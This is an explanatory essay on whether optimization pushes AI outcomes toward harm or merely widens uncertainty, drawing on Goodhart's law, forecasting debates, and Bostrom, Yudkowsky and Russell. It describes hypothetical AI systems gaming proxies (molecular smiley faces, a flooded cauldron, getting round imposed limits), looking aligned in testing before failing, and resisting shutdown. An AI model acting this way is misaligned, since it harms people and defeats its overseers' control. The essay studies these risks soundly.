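# Does strong optimization bias AI outcomes toward harm, or only make them less predictable?

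## Wider uncertainty and a worse average are different things

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety, who study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, disagree about whether strong optimization makes AI outcomes worse or only harder to predict. Optimization means searching among options for one that scores high on some measure. Developers optimize when they train an AI model, adjusting its internal numbers step by step to improve its score. A finished system optimizes when it compares possible plans and carries out the one with the highest rating. The measure is almost never exactly what people want. It stands in for something harder to define, such as the helpfulness of an answer, and the dispute is about what happens when the two differ.

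A forecaster facing an unprecedented technology can widen the range of possible outcomes, both good and bad, or expect worse outcomes on average. Some AI researchers argue that optimization justifies expecting worse outcomes. They say a search for the highest score favours options whose scores overstate how good they are, so errors that would otherwise cancel out end up in the same direction. Critics reply that novelty justifies only a wider range, or that real AI training does not search in the way the argument requires.

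People often confuse the two forecasts. The online essay *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* illustrates the confusion with an argument between two characters. Alice thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities, will probably end in an AI takeover or human extinction. Bob answers that humans are bad at predicting new technology, so her estimate should be lower. According to the essay, they disagree about what happens by default, not really about how uncertain the future is. Modern aviation succeeds by default, since a crash usually takes several independent failures at once, whereas a new computer program fails by default, since it crashes on the first run and fixing that bug exposes another. Readers who commented on the essay objected that nobody can say AI fails by default without a model of how it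 fails, and that Bob doubts exactly that model. Some arithmetic separates the disagreement about uncertainty from the disagreement about the average.

### Spread, shift and skew

Suppose we score how well a technology turns out, with higher scores being better, and the possible scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The centre of the curve is the average outcome, and its width is the spread, measured by the standard deviation. About two thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the average. A shift changes the average but not the spread. Suppose also that the average is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and we count any score below −3 as a catastrophe and any score above +3 as a triumph.

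| Forecast | Average | Standard deviation | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of triumph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Spread doubled | 0 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Average lowered by 1 | −1 | 1 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Both changes | −1 | 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Longer lower tail only | 0 | 1 | 1.8% | 0% |

Doubling the spread makes catastrophe about fifty times as likely, even though the average stays the same. So someone who sees no reason to expect worse outcomes from AI than from earlier technologies, but knows much less about what they will be, should still worry more about disaster. Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) criticises the opposite inference, from "We can't predict anything about it" to "it'll be fine". His criticism holds for a bell curve as long as the starting risk is small.

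Bob's reasoning does work when catastrophe is already more likely than not. On a bell curve, this is the only case in which extra uncertainty lowers the probability of catastrophe. If the average is −4, one unit below the catastrophe line, the chance of catastrophe is 84%, and doubling the spread lowers it to 69%. If the average is exactly on the line, the chance is 50% whatever the spread. The essay about Alice and Bob describes a forecaster whose own model gives a 99% chance of doom and who settles on 90% after allowing for the model being wrong. Doubling the spread of a bell curve that starts at 99% gives a similar figure, 88%. But the essay attributes the reduction to particular good surprises rather than to uncertainty itself. These include regulation that delays AGI by about ten years and faster progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

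Climate scientists draw the same distinction when they study how warming affects heat waves and cold snaps. In *An Introduction to Trends in Extreme Weather and Climate Events*, Meehl, Karl and colleagues (2000) point out that a change in spread affects the frequency of extremes more than an equal change in the average, provided that the extremes lie more than one standard deviation from the average. That threshold applies to small changes. For changes as large as those in the table, it is two standard deviations, where doubling the spread and lowering the average by 1 both raise the probability of a bad outcome to 15.9%. Closer to the average, lowering the average has the larger effect. If "bad" meant anything below −0.5, doubling the spread would raise its probability from 31% to 40%, and lowering the average by 1 would raise it to 69%.

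A count of disasters therefore cannot show whether outcomes have become more spread out or worse on average. The 2001 report of *Working Group I* of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate change, notes that even where records show a change in temperature extremes, it is often uncertain whether the average, the variability or both were responsible. The right-hand column of the table suggests looking at triumphs too, since a wider spread makes both triumphs and catastrophes more common, while a pure shift toward harm makes triumphs rarer.

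In statistics, a distribution is skewed when one tail is longer than the other. In the table's last row, outcomes can never exceed +1 but tail off slowly on the bad side. The average and standard deviation are the same as at the start, and 63% of outcomes are better than average, yet catastrophe is more than ten times as likely. People who say that AI outcomes "skew" toward harm usually mean that the average gets worse too. Novelty alone can explain a wider spread and the higher risk of rare disasters that comes with it, so the dispute is over whether optimization does more than widen the spread.

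### Proxies, errors and optimization pressure

The case for a worse average starts from the difference between a measure and the thing it stands for. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the relation as M = G + ξ. G is the true value of an option by the standard people care about. M is the proxy, the measurable stand-in that a search or training process optimizes. ξ (xi) is the error, which is positive when the proxy overstates an option's value. One of their examples is the good scientist. Nobody can write a formula for being a good scientist, so institutions judge the impact of a scientist's work, and because impact is also hard to measure, they count citations. Machine learning also relies on a proxy, because developers want a model that is accurate on new data, but training improves its accuracy on a fixed collection of examples.

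Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Bloom and Nesov, in *Goodhart's Law*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrate it with a story about a Soviet factory that officials graded on the number of shoes it produced. The number was a reasonable guide to productivity until the factory began turning out tiny shoes. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on AI risk, uses the term edge instantiation for the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be an extreme, unnatural case like this one.)

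How badly a proxy misleads can depend on optimization pressure, which is how strongly a process favours high proxy scores. Taking the best of a million options exerts far more pressure than taking the better of two. El-Mhamdi and Hoang express pressure as the share of options that survive the selection, so keeping the top 1% is stronger optimization than keeping the top 10%. The wiki entry *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, uses a logarithmic scale instead. A result that would take a million random tries to match represents log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9, bits of optimization, and a one-in-a-hundred result represents 6.6 bits.

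The same entry gives an example from chess. Someone playing against Magnus Carlsen, or against the chess program Stockfish, can predict who will win much more easily than the next move. Strong optimization can make the details of what happens harder to foresee and the direction easier to foresee, so "AI will be unpredictable" and "AI will predictably go wrong" are compatible claims. But the outcome an observer can predict is a high score on the optimizer's target. In chess the target is winning, and there is no gap between proxy and true value. Where there is a gap, a high proxy score leaves open whether the true value is high, middling or terrible.

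### Disappointment and harm

Because the proxy is the sum of true value and error, an option can rank at the top because it is good, overrated, or both. Suppose that true value and error vary independently across the options, each on a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. An option with a proxy score of 4 will then have, on average, a true value of 2 and an error of 2. Anyone who expected a true value of 4 will be disappointed, but choosing by the proxy was still much better than choosing at random, which gives an average true value of 0.

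Disappointment means that the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate, while harm relative to baseline means that it turns out worse than an option picked without optimizing. Decision analysts call the tendency toward disappointment the optimizer's curse, because the option with the highest estimate is on average overestimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The example above has plenty of disappointment and no harm. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the same pattern for normally distributed errors, where the true value is predictably below the proxy score but higher than it would have been without selection. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The recruits will play less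 well than their height suggests, but they will probably still beat a team of people chosen at random.

A different arrangement of errors reverses the result. *Goodhart's Curse*, a wiki article on a term Yudkowsky coined for the tendency of a search to select a proxy's overestimates, describes a choice among ten actions. Five have a true value of $10 each, and the estimates of their value have errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five have a true value of −$20 each, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $100. None of the estimates is biased, but the highest estimate among the bad five will usually be far above the highest among the good five, so a chooser who takes the highest estimate picks a bad action about 90% of the time. The average result is about −$17, compared with −$5 for picking at random. The results differ because the worst options here are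 also the ones people understand least, whereas in the bell-curve example the errors were just as large for good options as for bad ones.

So selecting on almost any imperfect measure leads to disappointment, but it leads to harm only under an extra condition. The article on *Goodhart's Curse* notes that if two quantities follow a joint bell curve and rise together, picking the highest value of the visible one is the best way to get a high value of the hidden one. It also says that nobody has yet convincingly spelled out when the curse applies.

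A further comparison, between continuing to optimize and stopping earlier, falls between these two and causes some confusion. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies AI training by reward and describes a critical point beyond which further optimization of an imperfect proxy lowers performance on the true objective. A system that climbs from 0 to 10 and then slides back to 6 has lost something by continuing, but it is still well above where it began. It would show harm relative to baseline only if it fell below 0. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls optimization "actively harmful" once further pressure lowers the expected true value, while *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reserves its worst category for cases where the true value heads toward its minimum.

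### One choice, one system, the world

The examples so far concern a single choice, but people who debate AI risk mostly care about how whole systems behave and what they do to the world. For example, a video platform's software might recommend whatever will keep people watching. Each recommended video is a single choice, while the system's behaviour is the pattern across millions of recommendations, including their gradual effect on what viewers want to see. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a simple loop of this sort, in which recommendations change the user's preferences, and find that optimizing the proxy can damage the true goal even there. The outcome for the world also depends on rival platforms, regulators, and viewers who get bored and leave.

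A shift in the average matters more, relative to the spread, as choices accumulate. Suppose the outcome of each choice has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of −0.1 instead of 0. For one choice, the shift only raises the chance of a below-zero result from 50% to 54%. Over 10,000 independent choices, the total averages −1,000 instead of 0, with a standard deviation of only 100, so a total above zero is practically impossible. This happens because the random errors largely cancel while the small shift adds up. The cancelling depends on independence, however, and many copies of one AI model may well make the same mistake at the same time.

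Evidence about one system's errors is therefore relevant to the larger question but doesn't settle it. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper, reports that the longer AI models spend reasoning and acting, the more their failures vary from one attempt to the next. It suggests a future in which AI sometimes causes industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That pattern would be more reassuring in a single system, but its effect on the world would depend on how large the accidents were and whether anyone could recover from them. The damage from a consistently biased system would likewise depend on whether other people, institutions or machines caught the bias in time.

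## The case that novelty only widens uncertainty

Predictions about new technology have a poor record, and this is the starting point for the view that AI's novelty widens the range of outcomes without making them worse on average. Engineers first developed the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines. Bell Laboratories initially turned down a patent application for the laser because it saw no use for lasers in the telephone business. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) cites both as technologies whose development nobody could have forecast. If such forecasts can err in either direction, a forecaster who admits this should consider both very good and very bad outcomes more likely.

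Someone who holds this view will also distrust a detailed story of how AI ends in disaster. Each added step makes the story less probable, even when it makes the story more convincing. A chain of ten events, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has only an 11% chance of happening in full. A forecaster should therefore discount such a story and move back toward a prior, the probability of disaster they would have given before hearing it. This is reassuring only if the prior is low, and people disagree about where a low prior would come from.

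### Cowen's radical agnosticism

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody today, whether an AI executive or an AI pessimist, can foresee the long-term or even medium-term effects of AI. Most living Americans, he writes, have spent their whole lives under two unusual conditions: American dominance, which kept them fairly safe, and the absence of truly radical technological change. He thinks AI is ending the second. He compares it to the printing press, whose effects nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea of. The press enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao and, together with other innovations, brought on an age of religious wars.

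He concludes that "radical agnosticism is the correct response". He considers existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, a distant possibility, but he thinks the same of every other specific future. He also explains why thoughtful people keep arguing themselves into alarm. Destroying things is easier than creating them, and it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a transformed society would work. So the longer people reason about a future they can imagine however they like, the more pessimistic they become, whatever the real odds are.

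Cowen expects readers to object that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that the period of calm is ending anyway, and people should ask what they will get in return for the upheaval. The benefits he lists include widely available intelligence, help with other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership. He also supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and has funded some of it.

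This answer is about what to do and leaves the size of the risk open. Cowen is also not completely agnostic, since he expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad. His examples, printing and fire, are technologies that humanity survived, but people can't cite a technology that wiped humanity out because no one would be alive to do so.

Other writers support parts of his case. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* accepts probabilities in fields where people can check their estimates against outcomes. AI researchers can observe how often current alignment techniques fail, much as doctors could observe how many COVID patients needed hospital care. But turning such findings into a "15% chance of extinction" requires several further judgments that no outcome has tested. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticises people who doubt every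 particular story of AI catastrophe but still give catastrophe in general a probability of a few percent. It argues that a disaster with a precedent does not justify a minimum probability of 1% or 5% for a far larger, unprecedented one.

### Alexander's three readings

Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* replies directly to Cowen. Alexander says he had trouble working out the strong version of Cowen's argument, so he considers three possibilities and tests them on the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. That situation is as uncertain as anyone could imagine, but few people would conclude that it was nothing to worry about.

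Perhaps Cowen means that things rarely kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence people should stay close to that low base rate. Alexander replies that there is no base rate for alien starships, and that for AI the base rate depends on the comparison. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed off humanity. But by his count, a more intelligent species has replaced its ancestor about a dozen times in human evolution, and the ancestor was wiped out each time. The risk would be near 0% based on the first comparison and near 100% based on the second. Choosing between them requires an argument about which one AI resembles more, and Alexander says Cowen has not given that argument.

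Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one of many possible futures, so its probability must be small. Alexander illustrates the argument with stories about aliens who are friendly, dead, missionaries or only interested in buying uranium. If one of a hundred such stories ends in extinction, the risk appears to be 1%, and adding a hundred more that don't would halve it. This reasoning wrongly treats every story as equally likely, however specific it is. The same reply applies to the argument that detailed stories of disaster are unlikely. A particular ten-step account may well be improbable, but thousands of other accounts may also end in disaster.

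The remaining possibility is a rule to treat anything unproven as impossible. Alexander compares this to the early days of the coronavirus, when doctors said there was no evidence that it spread between humans, although nobody had studied the question. He thinks someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and anyone who gives a different number should justify it. He estimates a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction, which he says he reached by thinking about the question at length.

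Alexander is right that uncertainty alone does not support a low estimate of the risk. But his claim that Cowen infers safety from uncertainty is less fair, because Cowen's call to go ahead also depends on his belief that the calm period is over and on the benefits he expects.

### When ignorance is bad news

*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* explains how ignorance could make a forecast more pessimistic. It distinguishes cases where success is the default, such as aviation, from cases where failure is the default, such as new computer programs. According to the essay, failure is typically the default when people attempt something for the first time or face a competent adversary, and AGI may involve both.

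Computer security is its main example. Suppose a company's head of software security thinks the system is almost certainly insecure. Hearing that they don't fully understand the system and might be wrong would be no comfort, because attackers look for whatever the defenders have missed. A gap in the defenders' understanding is therefore more likely to let an attacker in than to keep one out.

The essay also recommends being uncertain about specific things, because whether uncertainty supports pessimism or optimism depends on what it is about. Not knowing what the first AI to surpass human scientists will be good and bad at is a reason for pessimism, because any safety plan that relies on a guess about its abilities may fail. Uncertainty about whether regulation will delay AGI is a reason for optimism, since a delay is one of the essay's possible good surprises. The essay adds that people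 who gave a 90% chance of a COVID disaster in February 2020 were right about the overall result even though they got many details wrong. One success picked in hindsight is weak evidence of how often such forecasts come true, but it does show that someone can have good reason to expect a bad outcome without knowing the details.

The commenters who defended Bob questioned the assumptions behind the claim that AI fails by default. One wrote that the claim holds only if a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, arises by accident with an essentially random goal. Another compared the argument to a debate about a huge bomb made from a hypothetical chemical. The pessimist asks whether anyone could defuse the bomb, while the sceptic asks whether anyone can make or store the chemical, and whether it would react at all. The essay's author agreed that it should not persuade a sceptic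 on its own. The commenters are right that calling AI a default-failure case needs its own evidence, but so does treating it as a default-success case by assuming that disaster would take an unlikely series of failures.

### Uncertainty about every step

A more mathematical argument assumes such a series. It comes from an entry in an essay contest on AI risk run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The entry uses philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-step model, in which AI causes a catastrophe only if every step happens. Among other things, developers must have strong incentives to build powerful goal-directed systems, alignment must prove hard, some systems must seek power in unintended ways, and people must fail to stop them.

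The entrant asked 42 readers of websites that discuss AI risk how probable they thought each of the six steps was. A computer then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Each result stands for the level of risk in one possible world. The risk was below 3% in about half of these worlds and 50% or more in about one in twenty.

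Low-risk worlds are common because no high answer can make up for a very low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a probability of 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves it at 1.3%. The entrant summarized the risk across all 5,000 worlds with a geometric mean of 1.6%. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, the geometric mean of three is the cube root, and so on. The entrant applied this to odds, counting a 20% risk as 1 to 4, and converted the result back to a probability. When most of the numbers are small, the geometric mean is lower than the ordinary (arithmetic) mean.

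Several readers objected that the arithmetic mean is the right one for this purpose. If a forecaster does not know which world is the real one, the probability of catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(world) × P(catastrophe in that world),

which is the arithmetic mean of the risks, weighted by how likely each world is. One reader gave an example with two coins, where a player wins only if both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The player's chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which makes it 25% overall, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss earns $5 on average, yet someone who relied on the 9% figure would turn it down.

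The arithmetic mean across the entrant's own simulated worlds is 9.65%, six times the headline figure. The entrant borrowed the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it to explain why nobody has detected alien civilisations. If a coin toss decides whether the universe contains ten billion other civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but there is still a 50% chance that nobody else exists. That average misleads because the question is whether the number is zero. With AI, the quantity being averaged is already a probability, so if a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the overall risk is 18%.

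Uncertainty about the steps does not reduce this average. As long as the answers for different steps vary independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so respondents could spread their answers much more widely around the same averages without changing the overall probability. The contest entry therefore describes a spread of mostly low risks with a long high-risk tail, and gives no reason to expect a lower average risk.

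The answers may not be independent either. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% for all six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation picks one of their answers at random for each step, the average falls to 2.6%, because most of the simulated worlds combine answers from two people who disagree on every step. When the entrant kept each respondent's answers together, the arithmetic mean rose to about 17% and the geometric mean to 2.3%. Leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers for each step raised the geometric mean to about 7%.

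The spread is still useful for deciding what to investigate. In the entrant's example, a bad electrician wired some of the houses in a neighbourhood. Those houses have a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and the rest have a 1% chance, so an owner should find out who did the wiring before buying insurance priced at the average. But low-risk worlds are common here because the model assumes that every step must go wrong. If six things all had to go right for humanity to survive, the same arithmetic would make worlds with a low chance of survival common.

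### Indifference depends on how people divide the possibilities

Perhaps a forecaster could avoid choosing between such models by using what philosophers call the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities the same probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. Alexander's 50% for a statement nobody knows anything about is an example. But if only one of four outcomes can happen, giving each of them 50% would add up to 200%. The forecaster has to decide how many possibilities there are before dividing the probability among them.

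Grossi uses a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to show how much this decision matters. In their model, humanity survives if any one of four safeguards works. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If powerful AI arrives, it might have goals that do not lead it to destroy humanity (alignment), or people might detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). An indifferent person gives each safeguard a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed, so the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The table gives this figure and the results of dividing the possibilities differently.

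| How the indifferent person divides the possibilities | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four safeguards | 6.25% |
| The same four, but separating oversight that needs aligned AI from other oversight | 9.4% |
| The same four, but also separating oversight that works through a research ban | 10.4% |
| Four safeguards plus one for everything nobody has thought of | 3.1% |
| Four safeguards plus four that nobody has thought of | 0.39% |

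The 9.4% figure allows for the fact that people may need AI to oversee other AI. Such oversight cannot work once alignment has failed, so its chance of success falls from 50% to 25%. The last two rows change the estimate in the opposite direction, because each unknown safeguard gives humanity another 50% chance of survival. The highest figure in the table is about 27 times the lowest, even though the person knows equally little in every row.

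All these figures are low because the model lists things that might save humanity. Someone could just as well list four dangers, give humanity a 50% chance of getting past each one, and conclude that catastrophe has a probability of 93.75%. Grossi concludes that nobody can sensibly give a number, or even a range, for the safeguards that people have not thought of. The probability of catastrophe then depends on what someone assumes about those safeguards. A forecaster who discounts a story of doom toward a "broad prior" has therefore already decided how to divide the possibilities, and so has a pessimist who starts from a high prior.

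People who start with different priors normally move closer together as they learn more. The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that this does not happen with AI catastrophe. It calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework gives roughly the same answer from the available evidence. The chance that a huge asteroid will hit Earth is canonical, even though no human has seen it happen, because astronomers agree on how orbits work and keep collecting relevant data.

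The essay contrasts two frameworks for AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and Yudkowsky has mocked the comparison with a parable in which AGI is an approaching asteroid. Another year without a catastrophe fits both frameworks about equally well. In probability theory, the odds after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than the other. A ratio of 1.1 would move someone from 10% to about 11%, or from 90% to about 91%.

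Some evidence could even move people's estimates of the risk further apart. Suppose a new AI system finds large numbers of unknown security flaws in software. One person takes this as a sign that AI abilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, and raises their estimate. Another lowers theirs because they expect the warning to prompt governments to act in time. According to the essay, averaging over many models of the future does not settle the disagreement either, because simpler models get more weight and people's frameworks affect which models they consider simple.

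The essay recommends that both sides agree in advance on an observable event that would come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources. They would also have to agree on which way that event should move their estimates. This remedy shows how much the argument relies on the assumption that present evidence fits both frameworks. That assumption is plausible if the evidence is only that no catastrophe has happened yet. It is less plausible when the dispute is about a mechanism that would already be at work in today's AI systems, since researchers can look for it.

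### What the view must deny

If novelty only widens uncertainty, the future is like a random draw from possibilities that nobody has foreseen. That is a reasonable way to think about printing or fire, because neither compares possible futures and picks one. If AI is similar, the things forecasters have overlooked should help about as often as they hurt, and forecasting errors should largely cancel out.

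Errors do not cancel out in the computer-security example, because the attacker searches for the defenders' mistakes. Anyone who says that novelty changes only the spread of outcomes must deny that something similar happens when an AI system searches for the highest-scoring option, or when developers train it to score well. This would be a problem even if the system were not hostile, as long as its search favoured options whose scores overstate their value and those options did real damage. Cowen already accepts that a one-sided process can skew errors, since he thinks people tell too many stories of destruction because those are the easiest to tell. His position requires that AI systems have no comparable tendency to choose destructive options.

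## The case that goal-directed search selects for harm

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell think that AI systems may well have such a tendency. In their view, a system that searches for the best way to reach a goal can easily settle on one that is bad for people, even if nobody who built it wanted to cause harm. Each of them stresses a different part of the argument. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

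1. The system compares many options and takes the one with the highest proxy score.
2. The score omits or misstates some of what people value.
3. The highest scores belong to unfamiliar options, where nobody has checked whether the score still tracks true value.
4. Most arrangements of the omitted values are bad for people.
5. So the system's choice will predictably be bad, although nobody can say which option it will choose.

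### Where the premises come from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes how a system could do what its programmers asked and still cause a disaster. He calls this perverse instantiation, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Perverse instantiation* defines as satisfying an AI's goals in ways that its programmers did not intend. If the goal is to make people smile, the programmers may imagine an AI that tells jokes, but it could also paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. According to a summary of the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, human biases and filters lead people to overlook such methods, and an AI may lack those filters. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the book, notes that failures of this sort can happen only after developers have succeeded in building an unprecedentedly competent system.

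*Edge instantiation*, a wiki article Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, explains why the winning option tends to be extreme as well as unexpected. Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI alignment, once proposed giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, learned from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. More faces mean a higher score, and halving a face's height, width and depth lets the system make eight times as many from the same material, so it has a reason to keep shrinking them until they cannot get any smaller. If the only problem were that the word "smile" is ambiguous, the system might pick any of the things that look like smiles, and the result could be surprising without being extreme. The faces are so small because the system maximizes their number. Yudkowsky treats this as a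 special case of an unforeseen maximum, which arises when programmers think of some options that would score well but miss another that scores higher.

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, writes that if a system optimizes n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". For example, delivery software whose objective includes delivery times but not drivers' sleep would give up an hour of a driver's sleep to save one second. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that a proxy for what people care about can also be wrong because it includes everything but gives some of it the wrong weight, or because it measures something else that usually goes along with what they care about.

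The third premise comes from extremal Goodhart, a kind of Goodhart's law that Garrabrant described in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) and that Manheim and Garrabrant kept in their 2018 paper. In extremal Goodhart, a proxy that tracks true value in ordinary cases stops doing so at the extreme scores that optimization reaches. Garrabrant explains that situations with an extreme proxy score may be very different from the ordinary ones in which people observed the correlation. For instance, among people of ordinary height, taller people tend to be better at basketball. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, had a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. In the bell-curve example near the start, by contrast, a higher proxy score always meant a higher true value on average.

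Testing may not reveal the problem in time. Yudkowsky describes a system that learns to value smiles while it is still fairly weak. At that stage it can produce smiles only in ordinary ways that make people happy, so it appears to work well. Once it can make molecular smiley faces, the same goal leads it to make those instead. Developers who planned to learn from early failures would wrongly believe they had fixed them.

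### Filling a cauldron

Another of Yudkowsky's examples comes from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an AI system to fill a cauldron with water, expecting it to add four buckets and stop, but it floods the workplace. In the simplest version, the system's score rises with the amount of water touching the cauldron's interior, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four. The programmer then forbids the system to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds small machines that build more machines, which flood the room anyway. Yudkowsky calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. When programmers forbid one extreme plan, the highest-scoring plan left is likely to be extreme too.

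Capping the reward for water may not prevent a flood. Suppose the score is 1 if the cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 if it does not. Success is still uncertain, because a bucket might leak or someone might remove some water. The system therefore chooses the plan with the highest expected score, which for this goal is the probability of success. Adding four buckets might give a probability of 99.9%, while building machines that keep refilling the cauldron might raise it to 99.99%. The system would build the machines, because their expected score is higher by 0.0009 and the score doesn't penalize flooding the floor.

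A penalty of 0.001 for a flooded floor would make four buckets the better plan. But the programmer would have to think of the floor and everything else the machines might damage.

The programmer could instead tell the system to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Four buckets and the flood would both be acceptable, so the choice would depend on how the system generates plans. If one of its parts favours plans that take up the least disk space, and flooding the room happens to be the shortest, the system may still choose the flood. It could also meet the threshold by building a second system that maximizes the score. Yudkowsky concludes that a single maximizing stage anywhere in the process can be enough to produce an extreme result.

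This last version allows the flood but does not make it likely. A system that carried out the first acceptable plan it found might well add four buckets and stop, so a "good enough" rule could make extreme outcomes less common.

Yudkowsky lists three main ways to avoid the problem. Developers could build a system whose goals cover everything people value, which would make the second premise false. They could build one that never searches hard enough to reach extreme plans, which would make the first premise false. Or they could build one that avoids large effects on the world, although he wrote in 2016 that nobody knew how to define such effects formally. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) instead proposes a machine that is uncertain about what people want and keeps learning from their behaviour. It would generally avoid changing things whose value it had not learned and, under certain assumptions,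 would have no incentive to stop people from switching it off.

### Predicting the result but not the route

The conclusion combines a confident forecast of the outcome with ignorance about how it will come about. In *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. They consider the book's title an easy prediction and the exact course of events hard to predict. (Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

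The earlier chess example was a forecast of this sort. A weaker player can't predict all of a stronger player's moves, since anyone who could would play just as well. *Optimization* contrasts chess with a ball rolling down a mountain. An observer has to follow the ball's path to predict where it will stop, because the ball doesn't steer around pits on its way down.

In their versions of the smile example, Bostrom and Yudkowsky begin with almost the same goal but imagine different disasters. Bostrom imagines paralysed faces, and Yudkowsky imagines molecular smiley faces. Neither is a forecast, so showing that molecular smiley faces are implausible does not refute the argument. But two imagined disasters do not show that every high-scoring option is a disaster. The argument needs the fourth premise to predict what will happen to everything outside the system's target.

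### An extreme outcome may not be harmful

The first three premises give reason to expect an extreme, unfamiliar outcome, but they don't imply that it will be bad for people. An AI might design a bridge with a shape no engineer would have considered, and the bridge might be excellent. One of the main reasons to use AI is to find solutions that people haven't thought of.

Russell's statements differ on this point. In 2014 he wrote only that the solution an optimizer finds "may be highly undesirable" if one of the unconstrained variables is something people care about. In *If We Succeed*, he says that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and humans who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly. There he infers disaster from the first two premises without explaining why the outcome would go against the omitted preferences.

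Under certain assumptions, a theorem shows that maximizing a proxy drives whatever the proxy omits to the lowest possible level. Neth separates this result from the claim that the outcome is bad. In one of his examples, true value is the sum of happiness and beauty. Resources are limited, and each extra unit of either one takes twice as many resources as the unit before. (Formally, 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, where x is happiness and y is beauty.) Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy counts only happiness. The last row of the table changes his example by allowing beauty to fall below zero.

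| Outcome | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible balance | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Happiness maximized, beauty cannot fall below 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Happiness maximized, beauty can fall to −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

If beauty can't fall below zero, the starting point determines whether maximizing happiness does harm. A society that starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty has a true value of 6 and ends up worse off, at 4.25, while one that starts with 2 units of each has a true value of 4 and ends up slightly better off. If beauty can fall to −10, both societies end up far worse than they began. Lowering beauty from 0 to −10 adds only 0.07 to happiness, but a search for the highest proxy score will still make that change because the proxy gives beauty no weight.

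Giving a value the wrong weight does much less damage in this example than leaving it out. If happiness matters twice as much as beauty but the proxy weights them equally, the option with the highest proxy score still has about 98% of the best possible true value. The second premise covers both omitted and misstated values, but the argument for harm depends mainly on the omitted ones.

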